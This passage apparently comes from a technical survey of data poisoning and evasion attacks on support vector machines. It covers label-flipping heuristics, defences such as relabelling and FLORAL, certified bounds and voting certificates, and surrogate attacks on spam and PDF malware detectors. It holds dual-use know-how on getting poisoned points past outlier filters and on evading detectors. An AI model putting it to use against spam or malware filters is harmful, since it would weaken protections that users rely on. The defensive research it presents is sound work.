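No heuristic is strongest in every column, so a designer who tries only one may badly underestimate the worst case. On the parabola, for example, alfa-tilt gave 8.63%, while correlated clusters gave 21.75%. Against the linear SVM, alfa and alfa-tilt did less damage than the best random set, but only by five and three test points respectively. Carefully choosing which labels to flip made a much bigger difference with the RBF kernel.

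The highest error in the table is 21.75%, slightly more than twice the 10% of labels that were flipped. Xiao and colleagues cite a theoretical error floor of twice the flipped share, or 20% here, for learning under adversarial label noise. Like Kearns and Li's limit, this floor applies to the hardest learning problems, so it doesn't predict the error on this one.

### Five real data sets

The next experiment used 500 training points and 500 test points from each of five public data sets. Xiao and colleagues chose C and γ by cross-validation and averaged the results over five folds.

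| Data set | Features | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| dna | 124 | C = 0.0078 | C = 1, γ = 0.0078 |
| acoustic | 51 | C = 0.016 | C = 8, γ = 0.062 |
| ijcnn1 | 23 | C = 4 | C = 64, γ = 0.12 |
| seismic | 51 | C = 4 | C = 8, γ = 0.25 |
| splice | 60 | C = 0.062 | C = 4, γ = 0.062 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the four heuristics raised the error to close to 50%, while the three simple rules hardly raised it to 30%. The pattern was similar for both kernels on most data sets. Correlated clusters was the most effective attack overall, and raised the RBF SVM's error to almost 50% on dna and seismic. On acoustic and ijcnn1, alfa and alfa-tilt raised the error about as much in far less time. Flipping the farthest labels worked rather well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF SVMs.

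These attackers knew the training data and the SVM's settings, and no flip was harder or riskier for them than another. In practice, a wrong label on obvious spam is easier to notice than one on a borderline message, so the most damaging flips may also be the riskiest. Xiao and colleagues left both limited knowledge and flips of unequal difficulty or risk to future work. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a 2017 attack by Zhao and colleagues also works against linear models that the attacker can't inspect, including SVMs.

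### Why a bounded kernel didn't help

Christmann and Steinwart showed in 2004 that a bounded kernel, such as the RBF kernel, can limit how much small changes in the training data affect an SVM. But on the first artificial data set, where both SVMs started with the same error, the strongest attack damaged the RBF SVM more (16.38%) than the linear one (10%).

Xiao and colleagues explain that a bounded kernel limits an attacker who can move training points anywhere. This protection is irrelevant against an attacker who only flips labels, because that attacker can't move any points.

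The bound also applies to each point separately, so twenty flipped points close together can contribute almost 20C to an RBF SVM's score. If ten malicious training points form a cluster far from all the others and the attacker flips six of their labels, an RBF SVM can reverse its decision in that area without changing the rest of its boundary. A linear SVM would have to move its whole boundary, which would usually increase its loss elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a non-linear kernel may even make an SVM less secure against flips, because its boundary is easier to bend.

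### Spreading influence over more points

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) proposed the earliest defence, which corrects the matrix of kernel values used in training. The correction assumes that each label was flipped independently with the same probability μ. The expected product of two different points' labels is then (1 − 2μ)² times the observed product, while the product of a label with itself is always 1. With μ = 0.1, training scales the terms that link different points to 64% of their size and leaves each point's own term unchanged. This penalises large coefficients relatively more, so the SVM relies on more points and less on any one of them.

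*Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* (2017) has the same goal but uses a different penalty, and reports significantly better malware detection with contaminated labels. But an attacker who chooses which labels to flip violates the assumption that flips are independent, and spreading influence evenly offers little protection if the attacker controls a large share of the points.

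### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

The designer can try to repair the labels before training instead of changing the SVM. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) give each training point the more common label among its k nearest neighbours if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold η.

They tested this against their own greedy attack, LFA. At each step, the attacker tries every remaining flip, retrains the classifier for each one, and keeps the flip that does the most damage on validation data. Choosing 20 flips among 100 labels takes 1,810 training runs, which is feasible, but the result may not be the most damaging set of 20.

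The target was a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss on 100 points. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied its error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on MNIST ones and sevens, and 4.5 on spam. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its level without flipped labels on the cancer and spam data and was slightly higher on MNIST.

The main experiment used η = 0.5. With two classes, the more common label always has a share of at least one half, so this setting replaces every point's label with the majority label among its neighbours. That removes isolated flips very effectively, but it also mislabels some genuine points where the classes overlap, and the defence slightly raised the error when there was no attack. Raising η weakened the defence. The best k depended on the number of flips, and choosing it required a small validation set that the attacker couldn't alter.

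An attacker who knows about the relabelling can use it to corrupt more labels. In the cluster of ten malicious points with six flipped labels, let k = 9, so each point's neighbours are the other nine. A point that still has its correct label has six flipped neighbours and three correctly labelled ones, so the designer relabels it as legitimate. A flipped point has five flipped neighbours and four correctly labelled ones, so it keeps its legitimate label, and all ten labels end up wrong.

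Paudice and colleagues left for future work the case where attackers coordinate their flips or try to avoid detection. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) later gave a label-flipping attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers with provable guarantees. The attack targets the nearest-neighbour method, not an SVM trained on its output, but Paudice and colleagues' relabelling depends on the same majority votes.

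### Training against simulated flips

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, use label flips during training. Their method, FLORAL, repeats three steps:

1. Rank the training points by their current coefficients and select the top B.
2. Flip the labels of k of these points, chosen at random.
3. Take one step of SVM training on the altered labels, and adjust the coefficients so that they satisfy the usual constraints.

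Each round starts again from the labels the designer received. If some of these are already wrong, the mislabeled points tend to fit badly and have large coefficients, so FLORAL often flips their labels back. On Moon, an artificial data set with two features, FLORAL restored 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels.

Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with other defences under several attacks. These are the accuracies on correctly labelled test data with 25% of the training labels flipped, using RBF SVMs:

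| Data set | Attack | Plain SVM | Relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | farthest from a linear boundary | 71.7% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Moon | alfa | 75.0% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Moon | alfa-tilt | 72.2% | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| Moon | LFA | 82.2% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| MNIST 1–7 | alfa-tilt | 71.3% | 52.6% | 78.8% |
| MNIST 1–7 | largest coefficients | 74.1% | 79.5% | 83.0% |

The figures are from the end of training. Bal and colleagues also report the peak accuracy during training, but a designer would need clean test labels to identify the peak and stop training there.

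FLORAL beat the plain SVM in every row, by between 1.3 and 10.2 percentage points. Its advantage was less consistent when the attacker flipped fewer labels. The plain SVM was more accurate than FLORAL when LFA flipped 5% of the Moon labels (96.7% against 95.4%), and relabelling was more accurate than FLORAL when alfa flipped 10% (95.4% against 90.2%).

Relabelling did best against LFA, the attack Paudice and colleagues had designed it for, but against alfa-tilt on MNIST it did much worse than no defence. On clean data it lowered accuracy by 0 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the data set and the SVM's settings. Bal and colleagues used thresholds of 0.75 to 0.95 instead of 0.5, so some of these results may reflect the choice of threshold. The first row also qualifies the earlier finding that flipping the labels of distant points hardly affects an RBF SVM. If the attacker flips enough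 of these labels, whole regions are filled with wrong ones.

In the largest experiment, which used 20,000 IMDB film reviews, Bal and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the poisoned labels, with SVMs trained on features extracted from RoBERTa. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy was 77.2%, a plain SVM's was 85.8% and FLORAL's was 86.4%. Most of the improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from using an SVM on the extracted features, and FLORAL's adversarial training added only 0.6 points.

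FLORAL's simulated attacker is also not the strongest possible one. He picks points with large coefficients, whereas alfa-tilt tends to flip reserve vectors, whose coefficients are zero. In the toy filter he would relabel the email with two or four suspicious words and miss the two flips that do the most damage. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that defences may fail against attacks that adapt to them, and they tested FLORAL only against attacks designed for other classifiers or based on their own ranking. A harder test would let the attacker include FLORAL's training procedure in his search, but no such attack seems to have been published yet. Bal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, FLORAL's training converges to an equilibrium between the designer and the simulated attacker, but this result does not limit the error that a different set of flips can cause.

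## Upper bounds on the damage from manipulated training data

For an SVM, the simplest proof that limits the damage from poisoning takes only a few lines.

### A bound derived by hand

Suppose an SVM has no offset b and every input has norm at most k. The attacker replaces m training points with points of their choice. Let w be the solution on the original data and w′ the solution on the altered data.

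1. The penalty ½‖w‖² makes the training objective curve upwards, so any other vector costs more than the minimum by at least half the squared distance between them. On the original data, w′ therefore costs at least ½‖w − w′‖² more than w. On the altered data, w costs at least that much more than w′.
2. Add the two inequalities. The two objectives differ only in the hinge losses of the m removed points and the m new ones, so everything else cancels. What remains is that ‖w − w′‖² is at most C times the total difference between w and w′ in the losses of these 2m points.
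3. A point's hinge loss never changes faster than its score, and its score differs between w and w′ by at most k‖w − w′‖. Hence ‖w − w′‖² ≤ 2mCk‖w − w′‖.

Dividing both sides by ‖w − w′‖ gives

‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2mCk

so the score of any input changes by at most 2mCk². If |g(x)| is larger than this, the attack can't change the prediction. An attacker who only inserts points can move the score half as far.

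The argument also works in the space to which a kernel maps the inputs. There k² is the largest kernel value between an input and itself, which is always 1 for the RBF kernel. The argument fails for an ordinary offset b, because the penalty doesn't include b and so provides no curvature in that direction. The designer can avoid this problem by adding a constant feature to every input, which turns the offset into one more weight that the penalty includes.

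Suppose that k = 1, the training set has 1,000 points and the attacker replaces 30 of them. With C = 0.001, the limit is 0.06, and every prediction with a larger score is safe. With C = 1, the limit is 60. The objective is then 1,000 at w = 0, so ½‖w‖² can't exceed 1,000 at the minimum, and no score can exceed 45. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that any prediction is safe.

The small value of C also has a drawback. With C = 0.001, no score can exceed 1, so every training point has the maximum coefficient C, and the SVM just adds up the similarities to each class. Lowering C further would shrink the limit and all the scores in the same proportion, so it would protect no more predictions.

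The designer doesn't need clean data to use this bound, which is an unusual advantage. The distance between w and w′ is the same whichever of them he has. In the example with C = 0.001, if his possibly poisoned SVM gives an input a score of 0.1, an SVM trained on the original data would have put that input in the same class.

### The same calculation in private learning

In *Learning in a Large Function Space*, Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009) derived a bound of this kind while studying how to publish an SVM without revealing any individual's training record. They required differential privacy, which means that replacing one record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^β. The smaller β is, the less an observer can learn about the record.

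To meet it, they add random noise to each weight, in proportion to how much one record can affect the weights. They prove that, with F features, replacing one record changes the weights by at most 4Ck√F in total, in the notation used here. The factor √F appears because they add up the absolute changes instead of measuring straight-line distance. The derivation above gives 2Ck√F.

Privacy then gives some protection against poisoning. Replacing m records can change a probability by a factor of at most e^(mβ), which is about 20 when β = 0.1 and m = 30. If the noisy SVM has a 1% chance of misclassifying an email after training on clean data, the attacker can therefore raise that chance to about 20% at most. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) reports that in 2019 Ma and colleagues used private learners to certify accuracy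 under poisoning.

However, the noise can ruin the classifier. In the example with 1,000 training points and C = 0.001, if there are 100 features, privacy at β = 0.1 requires noise on the scale of 0.4 in each weight, while the typical weight is at most 0.1. With 100,000 training points and C reduced in proportion, the noise falls to 0.004, but 30 records are a much smaller share of the data. Rubinstein and colleagues also proved that no method can be both very private and very close to the ordinary SVM.

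### Why the bound fails on real data

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, trained linear SVMs without an offset, so the bound can be applied to their data. For the MNIST ones and sevens, their settings correspond to C ≈ 0.0077. The attacker may insert 390 images, or 3% of the training set, and each of the 784 pixels can range from 0 to 1, so k² = 784. The bound then limits the change in a score to about 2,350, but no score can exceed 400.

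The bound is loose because it assumes that every inserted point has the largest possible norm and pushes in the most harmful direction. It also ignores the clean data, which may keep the boundary from moving much. A tighter bound has to restrict where the attacker can place points and use the training data.

### Limiting where inserted points can lie

Suppose the filter that counts suspicious words trains on 4,000 emails, 1,000 each with 0, 2, 4 and 6 suspicious words. As before, the emails with 0 or 2 are legitimate and the others are spam. An attacker adds 120 emails, 3% of the original number. Before training, the designer discards every email whose count differs from its class average by more than 2. The average is 1 for legitimate email and 5 for spam, so this rule discards none of the clean emails.

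The rule g(x) = x − 3 has no loss on the clean emails. The worst email the attacker can get past the designer has three suspicious words, and its loss under this rule is 1 with either label. With C = 1, this rule's objective after the attack is therefore at most 120.5, including ½ for the penalty. Training minimizes the objective, so the trained filter's objective is also at most 120.5. Since every misclassified clean email adds at least 1 to the objective, the trained filter misclassifies at most 120 of them, or 3%, whatever the attacker inserts.

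Without the outlier check, the attacker could insert an email that contains 1,000 suspicious words and is labelled legitimate. Its loss under x − 3 is 998, so 120 such emails would allow a total loss of 119,760. That is far more than the number of emails in the training set, so the argument would no longer give a useful bound.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this reasoning into a general method. If the attacker inserts a share ε of the number of clean points, then for any classifier w that the training procedure could choose, the average loss after training is at most

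U(w) = (average loss of w on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of w on any permitted point)

Every w gives a valid limit, so the designer looks for the one that gives the lowest. The method does this with an online-learning algorithm, which updates a classifier after each new example:

1. Find the permitted point on which the current classifier has the highest loss.
2. Calculate U for the current classifier, and keep the lowest value found so far.
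3. Adjust the classifier slightly to reduce its loss on the clean data and on the new point.
4. Repeat until the number of points found equals the attacker's budget.

The lowest U is the upper bound, and the points found during the search form an attack. For a convex loss and a fixed set of permitted points, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the loss this attack causes approaches the upper bound as the number of inserted points grows. When the gap between them is small, neither the bound nor the attack can improve much.

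However, the two numbers measure the loss on clean and inserted data together. In the word-counting example, the attacker can reach the limit of 120 by inserting 60 emails with each label, each containing three suspicious words. All the loss falls on these emails, and the filter still classifies every clean email correctly. The bound is most informative about clean data when the SVM fits the inserted points, as it nearly always did in the image experiments.

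The method relies on two approximations. The first is that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on future data, which requires enough data and suitable regularisation. The second is that discarding outliers doesn't remove clean points that matter. The designer also has to run the method on data known to be clean. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, and say that it doesn't guarantee the performance of a deployed classifier.

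### Images that resist and reviews that don't

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their experiments on linear SVMs and combined two outlier checks. One keeps only the points within a set distance of their class average. The other, called the slab, measures this distance only along the line that joins the two class averages. They first gave the designer the true averages, which an attacker can't influence, and then averages computed from the poisoned data.

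| Data set | Averages used | Inserted points | Test error before attack | Highest test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST 1–7 | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

For the first two rows there are also certified limits of 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish. These are far more informative than the 4%, which is only the worst result among the attacks tried. An attack that follows the gradient of the test loss, like the one from 2012, did less damage than the points from the algorithm and seemed to get stuck in local optima. (The paper also settles a question about Mei and Zhu's attack, which they had described as a convex problem. They told Steinhardt and colleagues that this was incorrect.)

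The IMDB reviews have 89,527 features, one per word, and most are weak evidence of whether a review is favourable. These extra features give the attacker more room to place points but don't move the classes farther apart. The attacker's points also had to contain whole numbers of words. The upper bound ignores this restriction, which is one reason it is well above what the attack achieved on text. The rise in test error from 12% to 23% shows that IMDB is vulnerable, but the worst case could be higher.

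The limit for the word-counting filter also depends on the data. If the outlier check allows emails up to four words from the class average instead of two, the largest permitted loss is 3 and the limit rises from 3% to 9%. If the spam emails have 8 and 10 suspicious words instead of 4 and 6, the rule (x − 5)/3 separates the classes, the largest permitted loss is ⅓, and the limit falls to 1%. Both changes fit the conditions for resistance that Suya and colleagues derived for Gaussian data.

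The last two rows of the table are for an attacker who can also influence the outlier check. He places many points together to move a class average, which rotates the slab and makes room for points the original check would have discarded. At 5% or less, he couldn't move the averages of MNIST 1–7 far enough, and the estimated limit on the loss stayed at 0.12. These limits are less certain than the ones for true averages, because the method searches part of the problem by random sampling.

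### Filters that a coordinated attack gets past

An outlier filter may still work well in practice. Laishram and Phoha (2016) built one for SVMs, called *Curie*. It clusters the training points by their features, then adds the label as an extra coordinate and discards points that are far from the rest of their cluster, so a point with the wrong label for its surroundings stands out. They report that Curie works very well on MNIST zeros and ones, but they tested it only against points from the 2012 attack, which isn't designed to evade filters. An attacker could try packing his points into a cluster of their own, where they would all have the same label and none would stand out.

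Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past five filters at once:

| Filter | Which points it discards | How the attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from their class average | Searches only among points close enough to it |
| Slab | Those far from their class average along the line between the two averages | Searches only among points inside the slab |
| Loss | Those that an SVM trained on all the data fits badly | Inserts many similar points, so that the SVM has a reason to fit them |
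| SVD | Those outside the main directions in which the data vary | Inserts enough similar points to influence those directions |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Makes his points one another's neighbours |

Three of these methods rely on inserting many similar points. Koh and colleagues proved that this does not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM if the permitted region for each class is convex. The attacker can produce any classifier he could get from many different points by using no more points, placed at only two locations, one for each class. The reason is easiest to see for points in one class with a positive hinge loss. They affect the weights in proportion to the sum of their features, so the same number of copies of their average has the same effect. (The proof allows fractional copies.) Deleting exact duplicates helps little, because the attacker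 can add a little noise to each copy.

In the experiments, each filter discarded 5% of each class and the attacker could insert up to 3%. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error against all five filters, tested one at a time. The strongest attacks raised the test error on Enron emails from 3% to 24% and on IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that weren't designed to evade the filters were ineffective against them.

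The L2 filter was essential, because without a limit on distance the attacker can change the SVM arbitrarily. With the slab filter, the attacker could cause a few percentage points less error. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters contributed so little that the attacks would have been just as effective without them.

This attacker knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. Because the researchers measured his success on that same test set, some of the damage might not carry over to new emails. The inserted emails were lists of word counts, and a person might notice that they didn't form sentences. But Koh and colleagues were studying systems with too much data for people to inspect.

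With 3% of points inserted, a gradient-based attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but barely affected MNIST 1–7. The earlier certificate makes it unlikely that a much more damaging attack on MNIST exists at that level. With 30% inserted, the same kind of search badly underestimated the possible damage to MNIST. It raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, or 7.5 when it accounted for its own effect on the filter, while the specialised attack from 2017 had raised it by 39.

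Koh and colleagues also warn that stronger regularisation can make an SVM more vulnerable, even though it reduces the influence of any single point and lowers the bound of 2mCk² by reducing C. A heavily regularised SVM cannot fit a few inserted points without moving the rest of its boundary. The scores of clean inputs also shrink, so a smaller change may be enough to reverse them.

### Certificates from votes

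The designer can train many SVMs and let them vote, instead of analysing how one SVM responds to poisoning. Suppose the designer divides the training set into 101 parts, fixed in advance, and trains an SVM on each. Suppose also that 81 of the SVMs classify an email as spam. An attacker who replaces 30 training points can affect at most 30 of the SVMs. The vote is still at least 51 to 50 for spam, so the prediction is certified against this attack. The guarantee needs no assumption about kernels, C or outliers. But each SVM learns from about 1% of the data and may be much less accurate than one trained on everything.

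Randomised smoothing is a related method in which the designer trains on many noisy copies of the training data and predicts the class that wins most often. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to flipped labels. A simplified calculation shows how this limits the attacker's influence. If the designer flips each label with probability q before training, changing one true label alters the probability of any noisy set of labels by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.4 this factor is 1.5, and for five flips it is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. If one class wins 95% of the time, an attacker who flips five labels can raise the other class's share from 5% to at most 38%, so the prediction stays the same.

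Taken literally, this requires retraining the classifier for every set of noisy labels. Rose and Oprea describe the 2020 method as an efficient certificate for classifiers trained by linear regression. In ordinary least-squares regression, the score is a weighted sum of the training labels with weights that depend only on the inputs, so one can calculate the effect of random flips without retraining. An SVM's coefficients change when the labels do, so this shortcut doesn't work for SVMs. The general argument still applies to them, but the designer has to train many SVMs and allow for sampling error in the vote.

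Rose and Oprea combine random selection of training points with noise in the features, the labels and the test input. Their certificate covers an attacker who changes a limited number of training points, each by a limited amount, and can also alter the test input. The attacker can't insert or delete points. The certificate works with any learning method, so the base classifier could be an SVM.

Random selection alone gives some protection. If an attacker replaces 30 of 10,000 training points and each classifier is trained on 100 points drawn at random, about 74% of the classifiers are trained on none of the replaced points. A class that wins more than 76% of the vote on clean data therefore keeps its majority.

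All these guarantees apply to the vote. They don't limit how badly poisoning can affect an SVM trained once on the full data set.

### An exact answer for flipped labels

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) computes the exact effect of the worst label flips. The method was developed for neural networks, especially ones that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. As a network's layers get wider, training it becomes more like training a kernel method with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The method therefore treats the network as an SVM with this kernel, so it also applies to any other kernel SVM.

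Label flips suit an exact method because they don't change the inputs, so the kernel values stay fixed. The unknowns are the labels, which are either flipped or not, and the coefficients, which lie between 0 and C. At the optimum, every training point is also a margin, error or reserve vector, and binary variables can record which. The designer can then use a solver to find the lowest score that a test input can receive after at most L flips, with the SVM's optimality conditions as constraints. If that score is still positive, no set of at most L flips can make the SVM accept the input. If it is negative, the solver has found flips that do.

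The largest graphs that were practical were about the size of Cora-ML and Citeseer, two citation networks with a few thousand papers each, which is small compared with a spam filter's training set.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* that, for a neural network, this certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width. The certificate involves no such approximation for an SVM, because an SVM is the kernel machine it describes. Rose and Oprea credit this work and a 2026 paper by Gosch and colleagues with certifying graph neural networks and SVMs against poisoning, backdoors and label flips.

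### Following the training run

Another group of methods tracks how far an attack could push the weights at each step of training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers trained by gradient descent. The simplest version keeps an interval for each weight, containing every value the weight could have after any permitted change to the data. Each training step updates the intervals, and the final ones give a range for the score of any test input.

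For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the gradient of one training point has length at most k. If each step averages the gradients of 100 points and moves the weights by 0.1 times that average, replacing one of those points changes the step directly by at most 0.002k. The replacement also affects later steps, because the SVM then computes the clean points' gradients at different weights. The intervals have to allow for both effects, so they tend to widen as training continues.

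As with intervals in test-time certificates, the guarantee is always correct but may be too loose to be useful. The method covers attackers who make small changes to training points and attackers who add or replace points freely. The guarantee assumes fixed initial weights and a fixed data order.

The 2026 work on mixed-integer programming removes the pessimism by putting the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test into a single optimisation problem. The attacker can slightly alter up to a set number of training points, or replace them with any others from a bounded region. If the solver finishes, it returns the most damaging attack and proves that no other permitted attack does more damage.

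This certificate uses the hinge loss, which a solver can handle easily because it consists of two straight pieces. It nearly covers a linear SVM, but it applies to the weights after a fixed number of training steps, which may not have reached the minimum, and the basic training rule has no penalty on ‖w‖. Including the penalty would only add a term proportional to the weights at each step, so it shouldn't make the problem much harder. The main obstacle is size, because every training step adds variables and constraints. So far, Sosnin and colleagues have exactly certified only small linear models.

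## When the attacker lacks the model or must alter real files

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the trained SVM exactly and can set the input features to any permitted values. A spammer or malware author usually sees at most the classifier's output, and must produce an email or file that still serves its purpose.

### Training a surrogate

An attacker who relies on a surrogate needs his attack to transfer, meaning that it also works on the target. He can get labeled data to train the surrogate in two ways. He can query the target and use the labels it returns, as in the 2013 PDF experiment. The surrogate then learns the target's mistakes as well as its correct decisions, but the target's operator may notice or limit the queries. Alternatively, he can collect similar data that already have labels and contact the target only to deliver the finished attack.

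Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied attackers who make no queries and know the features but not the target's training data or learning algorithm.

### What transfer depends on

Let ℓ(x) = −y g(x) be the target's loss on an input with label y, and let ℓ̂(x) be the surrogate's. The attacker wants to raise the target's loss but can only compute the surrogate's. If the budget limits the straight-line distance to e, and both losses are roughly linear near x, his best attack on the surrogate moves a distance e along ∇ℓ̂(x). The target's loss then rises by about e·R·S, where

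S = ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂

R = ∇ℓ̂(x)·∇ℓ(x) / (‖∇ℓ̂(x)‖₂ ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂)

S is the size of the target's gradient, or how fast its loss can rise. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An attacker with perfect knowledge has R = 1. (For other norms, S uses the dual norm and the definition of R changes slightly.)

The formula is exact for linear SVMs, apart from limits on the feature values. S is ‖w‖₂, and R is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. To reach the boundary, the attacker must move a malicious input by g(x)/(R‖w‖₂), which is 1/R times the distance needed with perfect knowledge.

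The four-word filter has weights of 2, 1, −1.5 and −1. If the surrogate's weights are 1, 2, −1 and −1.5, R is 0.85, and the attacker has to move the message "cheap pills" by 0.94 instead of 0.80. He can't calculate R without the target's weights, so he doesn't know how far past the surrogate's boundary to go. His safest choice is to use his whole budget, as the attacks that Demontis and colleagues tested do.

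The third quantity describes how much the surrogate depends on the data the attacker happened to collect:

V = E[ℓ̂(x)²] − (E[ℓ̂(x)])²

The averages run over different training sets from the same source. If V is large, a change that looks damaging on one surrogate may look harmless on another and may fail on the target.

S and V are only comparable between classifiers trained with the same algorithm. Doubling a linear classifier's weights and offset doubles S but doesn't move the boundary. Doing the same to a surrogate quadruples V without changing the direction of the attack. In one experiment, a logistic regression classifier had the largest S of all the targets but wasn't the easiest to evade.

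### Evasion with a surrogate

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish eights from nines in MNIST, with 5,900 images for the target and a separate 5,900 for the surrogate. They scaled each pixel from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. These are the targets' test errors when the attacker could move each image a distance of 2:

| Attacker's surrogate | Linear target, C = 100 | Linear target, C = 0.01 | RBF target, C = 100 | RBF target, C = 1 |
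|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, C = 100 | 27% | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| Linear SVM, C = 0.01 | 80% | 70% | 53% | 50% |
| RBF SVM, C = 100 | 63% | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| RBF SVM, C = 1 | 76% | 66% | 58% | 53% |
| None needed (perfect knowledge) | 100% | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| No attack | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

A surrogate can produce a stronger attack when its settings differ from the target's. Against a linear SVM with C = 100, a surrogate with C = 0.01 caused 80% error, while one with the same kernel and C as the target caused only 27%. The alignment R explains much of this. Between two linear SVMs with C = 100 trained on different images, R was only 0.14, so the attacker would have to move about seven times as far as with perfect knowledge. Between two with C = 0.01, it was 0.88. With C = 100, regularisation is weak and the weights fit the peculiarities of the training set, which differ between the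 attacker's data and the target's.

The attacker doesn't need much data either. With only 1,180 images, attacks built on the linear surrogate with C = 0.01 still caused error rates of 47% to 72% on the four targets.

Strong regularisation also helps the defender. With perfect knowledge and a budget of 1, the attacker raised the linear SVM's error to 96% when C was 100, but only to 19% when C was 0.01. For the RBF SVMs, the error was 17% when C was 100 and 10% when C was 1. The linear figures should be the true worst case, but the RBF figures may be too low, although Demontis and colleagues started each search from two points to reduce this risk.

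However, hiding a strongly regularised SVM from the attacker does little to protect it. Its weights vary less with the training data, so a surrogate resembles it closely. At a budget of 2, the linear SVM with C = 0.01 had an error of 70% under the best of these surrogate attacks and 79% under the attack with perfect knowledge.

The results were similar for Drebin, the Android malware detector, when the attacker could only add features to an app. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps, adding five features raised the share of missed malware from 13% to 98% for a linear SVM with C = 100, and from 12% to 27% for one with C = 0.01. With 30 added features, stronger regularisation and keeping the model secret gave little protection. The SVM with C = 0.01 missed 95% of malware, and 90% when the attacker had only a surrogate of the same type.

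### Poisoning with a surrogate

To poison an unknown SVM, the attacker optimises points against a surrogate model, then adds them to the target's training data. Demontis and colleagues tested this by adding up to 125 such points to 500 clean images of eights and nines, so that poisoned points made up at most 20% of the total. They used eight surrogates: linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression and ridge regression (a linear method with a squared loss), each with strong and weak regularisation.

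| Target SVM | Error without attack | Attack optimised on the target | Most damaging surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, C = 100 | 4% | 34% | 41% |
| Linear, C = 0.01 | 4% | 9% | 26% |
| RBF, C = 100 | 3% | 37% | 42% |
| RBF, C = 1 | 3% | 14% | 13% |

In three of the four rows, an attack on a surrogate did more damage than the attack with perfect knowledge. The difference is largest for the linear SVM with C = 0.01, where the error was 9% under the perfect-knowledge attack and 26% when the inserted images were designed for a logistic regression classifier. An attacker who knows the SVM can use those images too, so a designer who tested only the perfect-knowledge attack would underestimate the worst-case error.

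Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better local optimum. Logistic regression also has no reserve vectors, so its gradient doesn't vanish, as an SVM's can.

For poisoning, the best surrogates were usually regularised about as strongly as the target, because this aligned their gradients more closely with the target's. Strongly regularised logistic and ridge regression were exceptions that worked well against linear targets in general. V mattered less than in evasion, and among the SVM surrogates a higher V even helped.

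Demontis and colleagues conclude that strong regularisation protects against poisoning as well as evasion. A small C limits the inserted point's coefficient and therefore the poisoning gradient. But testing only with the perfect-knowledge attack overstates the benefit. For the two linear SVMs above, the gap in error is 25 percentage points under that attack and 15 under the most damaging surrogate attacks. In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, the corresponding gaps are 14 and 6 points.

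Koh and colleagues, however, warned that strong regularisation can make an SVM more vulnerable to poisoning. The two sets of experiments used different data and attacks, so both findings may be correct. A designer choosing C for security would have to test several values against several attacks.

### From feature vectors to working files

An attacker who has found an evasion in feature space still needs a working file that matches it.

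In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFRate as it ran online. PDFRate uses 1,000 decision trees rather than an SVM, and its score is the share of trees that classify a file as malicious. The SVM in this experiment was the attacker's surrogate for PDFRate.

PDFRate used 202 features, such as file size and how often a keyword occurs. Public documents described 135 of them, and the attacker could change 68, including 33 that he could only increase. He changed them by adding content that PDFRate counted but PDF readers ignored, so the malware kept working.

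The test used 100 malicious files from PDFRate's own training data, nearly all of which had a score of 100%. Šrndić and Laskov trained an RBF SVM as a surrogate and followed its gradient with the mimicry term from the 2013 attack. The median score on PDFRate fell to 34% when the attacker trained the surrogate on files he had collected himself, and to 29% when he used PDFRate's training data.

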